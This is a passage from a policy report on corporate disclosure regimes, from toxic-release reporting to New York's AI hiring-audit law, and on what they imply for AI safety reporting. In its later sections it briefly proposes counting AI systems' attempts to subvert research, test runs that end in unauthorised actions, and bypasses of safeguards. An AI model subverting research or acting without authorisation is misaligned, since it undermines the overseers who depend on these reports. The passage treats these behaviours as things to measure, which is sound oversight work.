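This is a clear case of selective disclosure, because these companies had left out very little by the standard's own count and would have scored at the top for completeness. The A+ reports had also been checked by an outside party, which evidently didn't lead companies to include events they had decided to omit. Boiral had no comparison group of ungraded reports, so his method can't show whether the grades made reports any worse, and the mining and energy companies he studied generate more bad news than most. But the method needs only a news archive and the company's own report, and the companies in his sample that took the standard seriously would have been easy to recognise because their reports disclosed the accidents.

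### A pledge without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is the best-known case of companies adopting a policy without clearly carrying it out. The industry created it after gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The industry's American trade association required its members to commit to codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for members that ignored them.

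King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared how fast members and non-members of the programme reduced their pollution between 1987 and 1996. They used a public inventory of toxic chemical releases, to which American law required factories to report whether or not their owners belonged to the programme. Members did not improve faster, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

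Without a comparison to non-members, the programme would have looked like a success, because toxic releases were falling across the industry. The trade association could have given that impression by publishing accurate before-and-after figures for its members.

*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) later compared members' plants with similar plants owned by non-members and estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. A companion paper by the same researchers that year, however, found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by roughly two-thirds. Companies had their own reasons to follow the codes on preventing accidents, since an accident can destroy a plant and damage the whole industry's reputation, while routine pollution mostly harmed other people.

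If AI developers respond in the same way, they will carry out the parts of their safety frameworks that also protect the company. Self-interest may partly explain why Stelling and colleagues found frameworks more specific about security than about misuse, since the developer itself loses when a model is stolen.

### Comply or explain

Britain's corporate governance code explicitly allows partial adoption. A listed company must either follow each provision, such as having different people as chair and chief executive, or explain publicly why it doesn't. The idea is that no single set of rules suits every company. Shareholders are meant to judge whether a company's reasons for departing from the code are good, so the system depends on the quality of the explanations.

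Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, read the reports of 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and recorded their compliance with the governance code and their stated reasons for any non-compliance. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard, uninformative explanations, and shareholders apparently did little to make them give better ones.

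A typical weak explanation might read "The board considers its current structure appropriate," which any company could write about any provision. A useful one would state that the founder is serving as both chair and chief executive until a named successor takes over next June, and that a senior independent director runs the board's meetings on pay until then. Shareholders can disagree with that arrangement, and they can check in June whether the successor has taken over.

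Some evidence suggests that the difference matters. In *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine, company-specific reasons for departing from the code outperformed all others, including those that complied fully. This doesn't prove that explaining helps, since well-run companies may find it easier to write good explanations. But it is a good reason not to treat full compliance as the mark of a serious adopter.

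The form of partial adoption in AI that most resembles this is a developer declining some chapters of a code. xAI's stated reasons for declining two chapters of the EU Code would fail the test that British shareholders ought to have applied, because any developer could have given them and they don't explain what xAI does instead.

### When symbolic adoption became real

Nominal adopters sometimes become serious ones. *From Ritual to Reality* (Tilcsik, 2010) follows a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting system largely for show, while its managers went on distributing money as they saw fit. To keep up appearances, the agency had to hire people who knew how to operate the system, and these people believed in it. As they became more numerous and influential, the agency began to use the system to set its budgets.

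This is close to the mechanism that the first-step view of partial adoption relies on. If an AI company hires evaluators because a code requires a chapter on evaluation, those evaluators may, a few years later, have views on when models should be released. Evidence from one agency shows only that this is possible, and Responsible Care shows that it may not happen even in ten years. The outcome may depend on whether adoption brings in people with a stake in the policy or only adds paperwork for existing staff.

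The climate evidence weakly suggests the same pattern. Bingler and colleagues studied companies that set emissions targets through the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks such targets against climate science. They found no statistically significant overall effect on cheap talk, though it appeared to fall slightly a year later.

### Signs to look for in AI developers

The selective disclosure measure is the easiest of these tools to transfer. A reader can take a developer's share of all the requested items and subtract its share of the items that matter most. The table does this with the 2025 transparency index, giving all the weight to its 17 indicators on risks, safeguards and monitoring:

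| Developer | All 100 indicators | 17 risk indicators | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | 72% | 59% | +13 |
| OpenAI | 35% | 71% | −36 |
| xAI | 14% | 0% | +14 |

OpenAI is much more open about risk than its overall score suggests, and Writer is slightly less open. But Writer and xAI get almost the same difference, although Writer earned points on ten risk indicators and xAI on none, so the difference is useful only alongside the two shares. The difference also depends on the weights. Trucost could price a tonne of ammonia, whereas counting only these 17 indicators is a judgement, and a reader worried about copyright would choose others.

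Boiral's method transfers just as well. A reader can list the incidents that victims, journalists and government testers have reported, then look for each one in the developer's model reports. The events of 2026 provide a first list. Any such list should include only incidents the developer knew about when it wrote the report. A developer that explains why it can't discuss an incident should get some credit for admitting that it happened.

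The accounting research recommends looking for what else changed when the company adopted the standard. Signs of serious adoption would include a new team with the authority to delay a release, access for outside testers who can publish what they find, or a first report containing an embarrassing result. A press release, a logo and a page of links to older documents would suggest nominal adoption. Hiring alone is ambiguous, because a growing company hires for every department.

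A developer's response to persistent, specific questions is also informative. Investor pressure was associated with less empty talk about climate, and AI companies published a good deal of new information in response to requests made for the transparency index in 2024.

Scrutiny in general is a less reliable guide than the pollution research implies. Bogen and colleagues found that the most closely watched AI developers sometimes gave less detail in the Hiroshima questionnaire than obscure ones. One likely reason is that omissions are harder to detect in AI. Trucost could estimate a railroad's pollution from its revenue, so a company that hid a pollutant risked exposure, but nobody can estimate from a developer's revenue whether its model helps people make pathogens. A company watched by outsiders who can't detect an omission may only learn to write more carefully.

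#### Where the comparison breaks down

The environmental research covered thousands of companies, but the transparency index covers only 13. One unusual company can change a result in a group that small, and statistical methods that need large groups won't work. Researchers will learn more by following a single developer through many releases. If a company published full risk assessments for its last six models and stopped at the seventh, researchers could see the change without a comparison group.

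AI practice also changes too fast for a clean before-and-after comparison. A chemical plant in 1996 reported many of the same substances as in 1987, but an AI developer's models, tests and published commitments can all change within a year, as can the index that scores them. New California laws, which apply to signatories and non-signatories alike, also took effect just as researchers might have started measuring the effect of voluntary codes.

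The most serious difference is that AI safety has no agreed outcome to measure. Accounting researchers had share prices, and King and Lenox had an inventory of toxic releases that covered members and non-members of Responsible Care in the same units. Researchers can measure how much AI developers disclose, but can't yet show that those who disclose more have safer models. Responsible Care looked harmful when researchers counted pollution and valuable when they counted accidents. Someone evaluating a voluntary AI code would have to choose a measure without knowing whether a different one would change the conclusion.

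## What mandatory reporting has achieved in other fields

King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members only because American law required both groups to report their toxic releases. A compulsory rule covers companies that would never have volunteered, so readers can see more than just the companies with good habits. But a company can still decide that the law doesn't cover it, report late, report wrong figures, or publish accurate information that nobody can use.

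This section covers what companies had to report under eight regimes, how many did so, whether the data were accurate, and whether companies behaved differently afterwards. Researchers have measured changes in behaviour reasonably well for only three regimes, those on toxic pollution, mine safety and carbon emissions. For the other five, the evidence is mostly about compliance, and much of it is discouraging.

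### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986, two years after the Bhopal disaster, Congress passed a "right-to-know" law that created the Toxics Release Inventory. Since 1987, American plants have had to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each plant's figures. The inventory itself doesn't limit how much a plant may release.

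Most of the big polluters seem to have reported. Minnesota officials looked for plants that hadn't and found many, but Brehm and Hamilton wrote in 1996 that these tended to be small polluters, so including them hardly changed the totals.

When the first figures came out in 1989, companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day of the release, according to *Pollution as News* (1995). Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher figures. *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell furthest that day later cut their emissions more than others in the same industry.

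Supporters of disclosure hope for this sequence, in which investors learn something and the company cleans up. It doesn't prove that the fall in share prices led to the cuts, because shares probably fell furthest at companies with the most surprising figures, and these companies may also have had the most room to improve. The figures for the cuts also come from the companies' own reports.

#### Whether the reported cuts were real

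*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the chemical concentrations that EPA monitors measured. Plants had reported large drops, but the monitors didn't always show similar ones.

They also tested the reported figures against Benford's law. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, small first digits are much more common than large ones. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 30% for 1 and under 5% for 9. If the monitored concentrations of a chemical follow a pattern like this, honest measurements of its emissions should too. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not. People who invent or guess numbers instead of measuring tend to spread the first digits too evenly, though the test can't distinguish a deliberately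 false figure from a careless estimate.

Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. When ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate dangerous, cancer-causing air pollution that the inventory showed in Portland, the figures turned out to be wrong. The government also makes mistakes. In 2019, the EPA's inspector general warned that the public data on releases from publicly owned sewage treatment works were inaccurate, according to infoDOCKET's *EPA’s Inspector General Issues Management Alert* (2019).

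The EPA checks the data largely by contacting plants whose reports stand out. According to the agency's *TRI Data Quality*, these include plants with the largest releases, those with the largest changes since the previous year, and some that report suspiciously low or zero releases to air. These checks should catch errors such as a misplaced decimal point, but they would probably miss a plant that leaves out the same fifth of its emissions every year.

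#### How a threshold can make pollution seem to fall

Plants have to report a chemical only if they handle enough of it. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year for plants that manufacture or process the chemical and 10,000 pounds for those that use it in other ways. *What do we really know* (Bennear, 2008) uses Massachusetts data to study how these thresholds distort conclusions about pollution. When a plant drops below the threshold, its releases no longer appear in the inventory, even though it may pollute almost as much as before.

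Suppose that two plants process the same chemical:

| | Processed, year 1 | Released, year 1 | Processed, year 2 | Released, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 40,000 lb | 5,000 lb | 40,000 lb | 5,000 lb |
| Plant B | 26,000 lb | 3,000 lb | 24,000 lb | 2,800 lb |
| Actual total released | | 8,000 lb | | 7,800 lb |
| Total in the inventory | | 8,000 lb | | 5,000 lb |

Pollution fell by 2.5%, but the inventory shows a fall of 37.5%, even though neither plant lied or broke the law. A researcher could avoid this error by looking only at plants that reported in both years, but would then learn nothing about plant B.

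Lowering a reporting threshold has a similar effect in reverse. The EPA lowered the threshold for mercury to 10 pounds in 2000 and the threshold for lead to 100 pounds in 2001. Plants that had been releasing these metals for years appeared in the data for the first time.

AI reporting laws have this problem too, because they cover only models above a threshold of training compute. If a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations, SB 53 no longer requires a report on that model. Reported incidents could then fall while actual incidents rose. Readers of the toxics inventory can see that plant B has disappeared from it, but if a developer doesn't publish its training compute, outsiders can't tell whether a missing model report breaks the law or the model was below the threshold.

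#### Whether publication caused the cuts

Even where the cuts were real, companies might have made them for other reasons, such as ordinary pollution limits. Comparing chemicals within the same plant can help test this. If publication drives the cuts, releases of a chemical that a plant has only just started reporting should fall faster than releases of those it has reported for years. Bennear made comparisons of this kind and found that the difference was usually not statistically significant, although a couple of industries showed a small improvement.

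Companies also responded unevenly. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of establishments after the EPA added hundreds of chemicals to the list. The fastest to improve tended to be small, privately owned and close to their headquarters. Large firms reduced their total emissions but did not significantly reduce the particularly harmful ones. Because totals are measured in pounds, a pound of a mild irritant counts the same as a pound of a carcinogen, and a company can lower its total by cutting whichever emissions are cheapest to cut.

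Researchers also disagree about how the public responds. The economist Nicholas Sanders found that house prices fell by 2–3% where new inventory data appeared, whereas in earlier research households seemed to ignore the data. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* argues that neither persuasion nor market pressure changes environmental behaviour, and that disclosure rules work best when they act through the law, for instance by giving someone grounds to act against a polluter.

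The Toxics Release Inventory clearly gave investors and researchers information they hadn't had. The evidence that publication alone caused most of the decline in toxic releases is much weaker than the claim's popularity suggests.

### Putting public records where investors look

Two later rules come closer to isolating the effect of publication, because neither added much new information.

Before 2010, American mine owners already had to report safety information to the federal mine-safety regulator, and the records were public. The Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law passed that year, required owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include these records in their financial reports too. Other owners had no such duty, so their mines make a natural comparison group.

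Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) found that the change improved safety even though the content was already public. Their estimates vary slightly between versions of the paper, the final one of which was published in 2017. In a conference abstract, they estimated that injuries and safety citations both fell by about 11% relative to other mines. Karen Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, summarises a version that covered 151 mine owners and found about 11% fewer citations per hour of inspection and 13% fewer injuries.

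The figure for citations is more convincing than the one for injuries. A mine owner worried about investors could record fewer injuries without making the mine any safer, but government inspectors write the citations. Productivity also seems to have fallen, which makes the result more believable, because better record-keeping alone wouldn't slow down mining.

Christensen and colleagues think that the financial reports made investors more aware of safety. Fund managers who would never have searched a mine-safety database could see the citations in annual reports they already read. Share prices reacted when companies disclosed citations, and the reaction appeared stronger once the information was in a financial report.

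#### Britain's carbon rule

Since October 2013, listed companies incorporated in Britain have had to put their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The total covers direct emissions from their own fuel and facilities, and indirect emissions from the electricity, heat, steam and cooling they buy. Companies must also publish a ratio of emissions to some measure of activity, such as sales.

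Much of this was already public, because large industrial sites such as steel mills had to report their direct emissions to an open register for the EU's carbon market. But anyone who wanted a company's total had to find each site, work out who ultimately owned it and add up the figures. The new rule required the company to do that work and its board to approve the result.

*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares emissions from 2009 to 2018 at 729 sites owned by 24 British companies and about 100 listed companies in other EU countries. In a difference-in-differences calculation, British-owned sites cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others after the disclosure rule took effect (a coefficient of −0.082 on the logarithm of emissions). The estimates for whole companies range from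 roughly 7% to 9%, depending on which other company characteristics the calculation includes.

Emissions also fell by about 10% relative to sales, so a drop in production doesn't explain the result. The companies' gross margins didn't change significantly. Companies with a more complicated structure (many sites, several industries and a large share of their emissions abroad) cut their emissions less.

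This study is unusually strong because of the quality of its data. Companies in the carbon market need an allowance for every tonne they emit, which gives them a reason to underreport, so outside verifiers check the figures. Sites used the same method to determine their emissions before and after the British rule. Most research on disclosure relies on figures that companies have a motive to improve.

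The findings still warrant caution because twenty-four companies is a small group, and the same regulations also required other environmental and social disclosures, which may have contributed. The study also measured only direct emissions at European sites, so a company that shut down its own generator and bought electricity instead would seem to have improved.

The estimate has also changed considerably. In a 2020 version of the paper, Downar and colleagues put the reduction at 14–18%, with a 9% rise in production costs. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16% for the same law, but their data, which came from voluntary company disclosures and private data firms' estimates, were not as good as the data behind the 8% figure.

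Saeri and colleagues cite climate reporting as an example of how a reporting regime can mature. It began with inconsistent voluntary disclosures, then acquired a common framework and finally became compulsory, and they place AI risk disclosure at the start of the same path. The comparison is fair for the sequence, but the British rule could draw on years of verified measurements in a common unit, while a law that requires a summary of catastrophic risk assessments has no such register.

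### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the closest precedent in AI. An employer that uses certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for race and sex bias. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

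Local Law 144 requires employers to publish an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the law doesn't forbid a low ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students posed as job seekers in the autumn of 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After some follow-up with the employers, the study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 audit reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City.

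Nobody can show that this was mass disobedience, although it looks like it, because each employer decides whether the law applies and doesn't have to explain the decision to anyone. The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would have to publish an audit. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

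The study uses the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which the public can't tell whether an employer with no report broke the law or had nothing to report. Researchers can count the employers that comply but can't calculate a compliance rate, because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

#### What the published audits left out

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. That is suspiciously few, because people who work in the auditing industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Some auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer might reasonably calculate that a fine for not publishing would cost less than a discrimination lawsuit based on its own published figures. The city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation per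 day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 116 audits from 44 reports. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, overwriting the previous year's results.

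Many of the audits were also missing demographic data, which can greatly change the result. Suppose the tool that advanced 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women also rejected 25 applicants who hadn't stated their sex. If all 25 were women, the true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 125, or 32%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. This is the extreme case, but a reader of the published ratio can't rule it out. Gerchick and colleagues found that many of the tools could fall below 0.8 once they allowed for the missing data.

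#### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law and called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer protection department had found one problem in the postings of 32 companies. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints from the public, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

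Complaints were always a poor trigger for enforcing this law, because applicants rejected by a tool usually don't know that the employer used one, let alone how much its score counted.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and now has more capacity. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and that in September 2026 the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. Better enforcement would help with the sloppy audits, but it would do less about the employers that decided the law didn't cover them, unless the city also starts asking for their reasons.

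A frontier developer has less room than a New York employer to interpret a law's definitions so that the law doesn't apply to it, because compute is a physical quantity and revenue appears in accounts. But outsiders often can't see how much compute a developer uses. A public list of the developers that accept that a law covers them would reduce the uncertainty, because outsiders could see which companies were missing.

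### Missed deadlines, empty statements and a fine

The remaining regimes differ widely in what they ask for, and none has a measured effect on conduct as good as the carbon study's.

#### Clinical trials

American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results in a standard format on ClinicalTrials.gov, a government website, normally within a year after the trial finishes collecting its main data. A sponsor that misses the deadline can be fined more than $10,000 a day.

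DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had posted results for 41% of the trials on time and for 64% overall. Compliance hadn't improved since July 2018. Companies complied considerably more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors. Sponsors that ran many trials also complied much more often than those that ran few, which suggests that part of the problem was a lack of staff who knew the rules.

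The government had not fined anyone. The Food and Drug Administration sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. Researchers could still calculate these percentages because sponsors have to register a trial near its start, long before they know the results, so outsiders can see when results are missing. Neither Local Law 144 nor the AI laws require this kind of advance registration. A register of developers' planned safety tests would let outsiders see which results were missing.

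#### Conflict minerals and modern slavery

Another part of the Dodd-Frank Act requires public companies to tell the SEC whether their products contain certain minerals, such as tantalum and gold, that may have financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that about two-thirds of the companies that filed the first reports in 2014 couldn't determine which country their minerals came from. A manufacturer may be many suppliers away from the mine, and some of those suppliers may not know the origin either, so a company can honestly report that it couldn't find out and still comply fully.

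Supporters of mandatory supply-chain disclosure hoped that consumers and investors would reward companies that sourced responsibly. Maciá (2023), in *Mandatory Disclosure for Ethical Supply Chains*, notes that these rules have spread, although few researchers have tested whether they put any pressure on companies.

Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires even less. A company doing business in Britain with annual turnover of at least £36 million must publish a yearly statement of the steps it has taken to keep slavery out of its business and supply chains. It can comply by stating that it has taken none. An independent review for the government in 2019 estimated that about 40% of the companies covered weren't complying, and described some of the others as treating the duty as a box-ticking exercise. The Act sets no fines. The government can ask a court to order a company to publish a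 statement, but the order wouldn't make the statement more useful.

#### Germany's law on illegal content

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to publish a report every six months on how many complaints they received about illegal content and what they did about them. In its first report, for the first half of 2018, Facebook counted fewer than 2,000 complaints, while YouTube and Twitter each counted more than 200,000.

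Facebook's report counted complaints made through a special NetzDG form, which was hard to find, but left out many made through the ordinary reporting button. In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined the company €2 million for publishing incomplete figures.

The regulator fined Facebook for a misleading report, regardless of how well it moderated content, and could justify the fine because the law required a specific number. That number had already looked odd next to YouTube's and Twitter's. It would have been much harder to prove that a paragraph on Facebook's "robust complaints process" was incomplete. AI companies could undercount safety incidents in the same way if a law required them to report a total but each company chose which internal channel to count.

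### Comparing the regimes on five features

These cases suggest five features that might distinguish useful reporting from nominal reporting: a countable quantity, a fixed format, a user who can act on the information, a check on accuracy, and a penalty that the authorities enforce.

| Regime | Countable quantity | Fixed form | User able to act | Check on accuracy | Penalty used | Best-documented result |
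|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics inventory | Pounds released | Yes | Investors, local residents | Weak | Some enforcement | Reported releases fell, cause disputed |
| Mine safety records | Citations, injuries | Yes | Investors | Government inspections | Unclear | About 11% fewer citations |
| UK carbon reporting | Tonnes emitted | Mostly | Investors, customers | Verified site data | Unclear | About 8% lower emissions |
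| Local Law 144 | Impact ratios | Partly | Job seekers, barely | Private auditors, poor city review | Little sign of it | 18 audits from 391 employers |
| Clinical trial results | Results of each trial | Yes | Doctors, researchers | Some official review | No fines by 2020 | 41% posted on time |
| Conflict minerals | No | Partly | Investors, consumers in theory | Limited | Little sign of it | Most companies couldn't trace their minerals |
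| Modern slavery statements | No | No | Consumers in theory | None | No fines available | About 40% of companies not complying |
| NetzDG reports | Complaints | Partly | Regulator | Regulator | Yes | Facebook fined for an undercount |

All three reporting regimes with measured effects covered something that could be counted and had readers with money at stake. A number alone isn't enough, since Local Law 144 required one and most employers still published nothing. Clinical trial reporting also had a fixed form and expert readers, but more than half of the results were late.

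In the two clearest successes, the disclosure rule also took figures that another system had already produced and showed them to people who cared about them. Inspectors were already visiting the mines, and verifiers were already checking the factories' emissions. The evidence doesn't show that fines for bad reporting made the difference in either case, but the underlying data had legal force behind it in both. This is compatible with the argument in *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* that legal mechanisms matter more than market pressure, although the reaction of mining companies' shares fits poorly with the strongest version of that argument.

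Downar and colleagues take a similar list of conditions from a survey by Hombach and Sellhorn. A reporting rule can change what companies do only if the standard is precise and enforced, the rule makes something more transparent, and the information matters to a company's value. Managers must also be free and motivated to improve the reported figure. That last condition helps explain the conflict-minerals reports, because a company can't easily improve a supply chain it can't trace.

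This comparison supports only tentative conclusions. Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of five features, especially when several features tend to occur together. Many of the entries are judgement calls, and the last column mixes changes in conduct with rates of compliance. The column on countable quantities could also mislead. Researchers can detect an improvement only where there is something to count, so a countable quantity would look like a condition for success even if it weren't one. Modern slavery statements, for example, may have changed some companies' purchasing without anyone being able to measure it.

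A more basic difference from AI safety is that pollution and mining injuries happen every year, so a company's figures can improve from one report to the next. AI catastrophes are supposed never to happen, and a year without one is weak evidence about the risk.

#### How AI safety reporting compares

Of the five features, AI safety reporting is weakest on countable quantities. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments but doesn't specify any figure they must all publish. Developers could, for example, report how often outside testers got past a safeguard, or how many test runs ended in actions nobody had authorised, as the UK AI Security Institute did for its own tests. These numbers would depend on how hard the testers tried, so a law would have to specify the test as well as the unit.

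The format of AI developers' disclosures is partly standardized. The EU has a template for training-data summaries and a standard form for model documentation, and Illinois will require machine-readable summaries in model reports. California and New York let developers choose the layout of their safety frameworks, so two companies can cover the same topics in ways that readers can't compare side by side.

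Some readers of AI disclosures can act on them. Businesses and government agencies that buy access to models can choose another supplier, and the transparency index suggests that business customers already get more information than consumers do. Ordinary users are less able to act, and their position is closer to that of New York's job seekers. When a risk falls mainly on third parties, as when a model helps someone build a weapon, even a well-informed customer has little reason to switch suppliers, so disclosure is useful mainly to governments.

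There are still almost no routine checks on the accuracy of AI developers' disclosures. The American laws rely mostly on developers' own accounts until Illinois's annual audits start in 2028, so AI reporting is currently more like the toxics inventory than the carbon register. The EU's AI Office can check more, but not publicly.

California and EU law both provide for penalties, but the public doesn't know whether California examined the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. For more than a decade, sponsors of clinical trials could break reporting rules without paying the large fines the law allowed.

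## Designing partial or staged reporting requirements

Most reporting requirements start out partial because legislators rarely have the votes, and regulators rarely have the staff, to demand everything from everyone at once. Drafters have to decide which items to require first, which developers must report them, who receives them, what a developer must do if it omits an item, and what triggers the next stage.

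### Which items come first

One option is a small compulsory core, with everything else optional. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed such a core. The largest developers would have to publish a safety framework, certify that they follow it, and publish a system card with each model. Lying about compliance would be illegal. Anthropic wanted the rest to stay flexible because evaluation methods go out of date within months. Leading developers already published most of these documents, so one of the main benefits would be to stop them from withdrawing the documents as their models became more powerful.

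Despite that benefit, core requirements that cover only what leading companies already publish produce little new information. The climate evidence also suggests that companies will answer the easier optional parts and neglect the rest. The core should therefore include at least one item that developers would rather not publish.

The other option is to write the full list of requirements at the start and phase it in. Companies can then prepare for the later items, and readers can see how much is still missing. But a legislature can cancel the later items before any company has reported on them, and a list written years ahead may include tests that no longer measure anything useful.

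Choosing a core set of reporting requirements involves deciding when reports are due and how much of their content to specify. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it. A report due only at release would have come six weeks too late for the risks of that internal use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries of risks from internal use, but they leave most of the content to the developer.

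Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose 15 questions to fill that gap. They would start with four that they think offer large benefits at little cost or risk to the company:

1. What worrying behaviour does the developer monitor its models for, and how would it respond?
2. How do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
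3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of the changes to its training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

Only the last of the four questions must be answered with a number. A developer could answer the other three in the same general terms that xAI used for its security, so the last is most worth making compulsory. It would need a definition of "review", since a developer could otherwise count a quick glance as a review.

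*Measuring AI R&D Automation* makes the trade-off between usefulness and ease more explicit. In it, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), most of them affiliated with the research organisation GovAI, propose 14 measures of how far AI systems are taking over AI research. They rate how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive it would be for the company. Six of them are:

| Measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
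|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| Computing power needed for a given performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated research work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |

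A legislature that started with the easy and uncontroversial requirements would get staff surveys first and leave subversion attempts until near the end. Chan and colleagues rate the surveys as low in sensitivity partly because the answers are subjective and reveal little to competitors, but for the same reason they would reveal little to the public. The legislature should instead require the misalignment tests immediately and announce at the same time when companies must start counting subversion attempts, since they need time to build systems that detect them.

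The rule also has to specify which models it covers. Delaney and colleagues focus on internal systems that pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released, for example because they are more capable or lack the usual safety filters. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does privileged work such as writing training code, even if the public can use it too. The second definition is safer for a first stage because a public model can do much more damage inside the company training its successor than in public use, and a developer applying the first definition could overlook that risk.

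### Which developers have to report

Legislators can set thresholds by training compute, revenue, spending or capability. In its July 2025 proposal, Anthropic favoured a combination, with example thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) sets the threshold at more than 10^25 operations of training compute, plus either more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI or more than $1 billion in annual research spending. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would cover developers that have used at least 10^26 operations on a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

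Three invented developers show how much the choice matters:

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Annual revenue | $200 million | $50 million | $300 million |
| Annual research spending | $2 billion | $600 million | $700 million |
| Of which training | $800 million | $300 million | $400 million |
| SB 53's heavier duties | No | No | No |
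| Anthropic's 2025 examples | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's 2026 threshold | Yes | No | No |
| ARI's threshold | No | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 would not impose its heavier duties on any of the three developers. Developer A trains more efficiently, so ARI's compute threshold would not cover it. Developer B trains large models but sells almost nothing, perhaps because it keeps its best models for its own research. A revenue threshold would not cover it, although nobody outside such a company can examine its models. Developer C would have had to report under Anthropic's first example thresholds but not under its later ones.

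Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) argues that a compute threshold alone covers some harmless models and misses some dangerous ones. Google would use a threshold of 10^26 operations only until a standards body can define frontier models by their capabilities, such as whether they can meaningfully help with cyberattacks. A capability threshold tracks danger more directly, but a developer might have to test its model to find out whether the law applies, which would give it a motive to test less thoroughly. It is therefore better to use compute and spending to decide which developers must report, and then use capability to decide which of them must report more.

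These numbers will become outdated, so Anthropic proposes that an agency review them at least once a year. Staging a rule by company size may also save the regulator less work than it seems to, because Anthropic's 2026 threshold would cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

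### Who receives the information

A developer can report to the public, to a government or to its competitors. Reporting to competitors is the least familiar option, and developers have reason to avoid it because a company that discloses its failures may be at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own. In a voluntary scheme, developers could also commit in advance and pay a deposit, refunded in instalments as long as they took part in good faith.

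Reciprocity works only if a developer wants what the others know. A company that believes it is ahead on safety may expect to give more than it gets. A deposit would have to be very large to influence a company with billions in revenue. Peer disclosure is probably most useful for information that every developer needs quickly, such as a new way to bypass safeguards.

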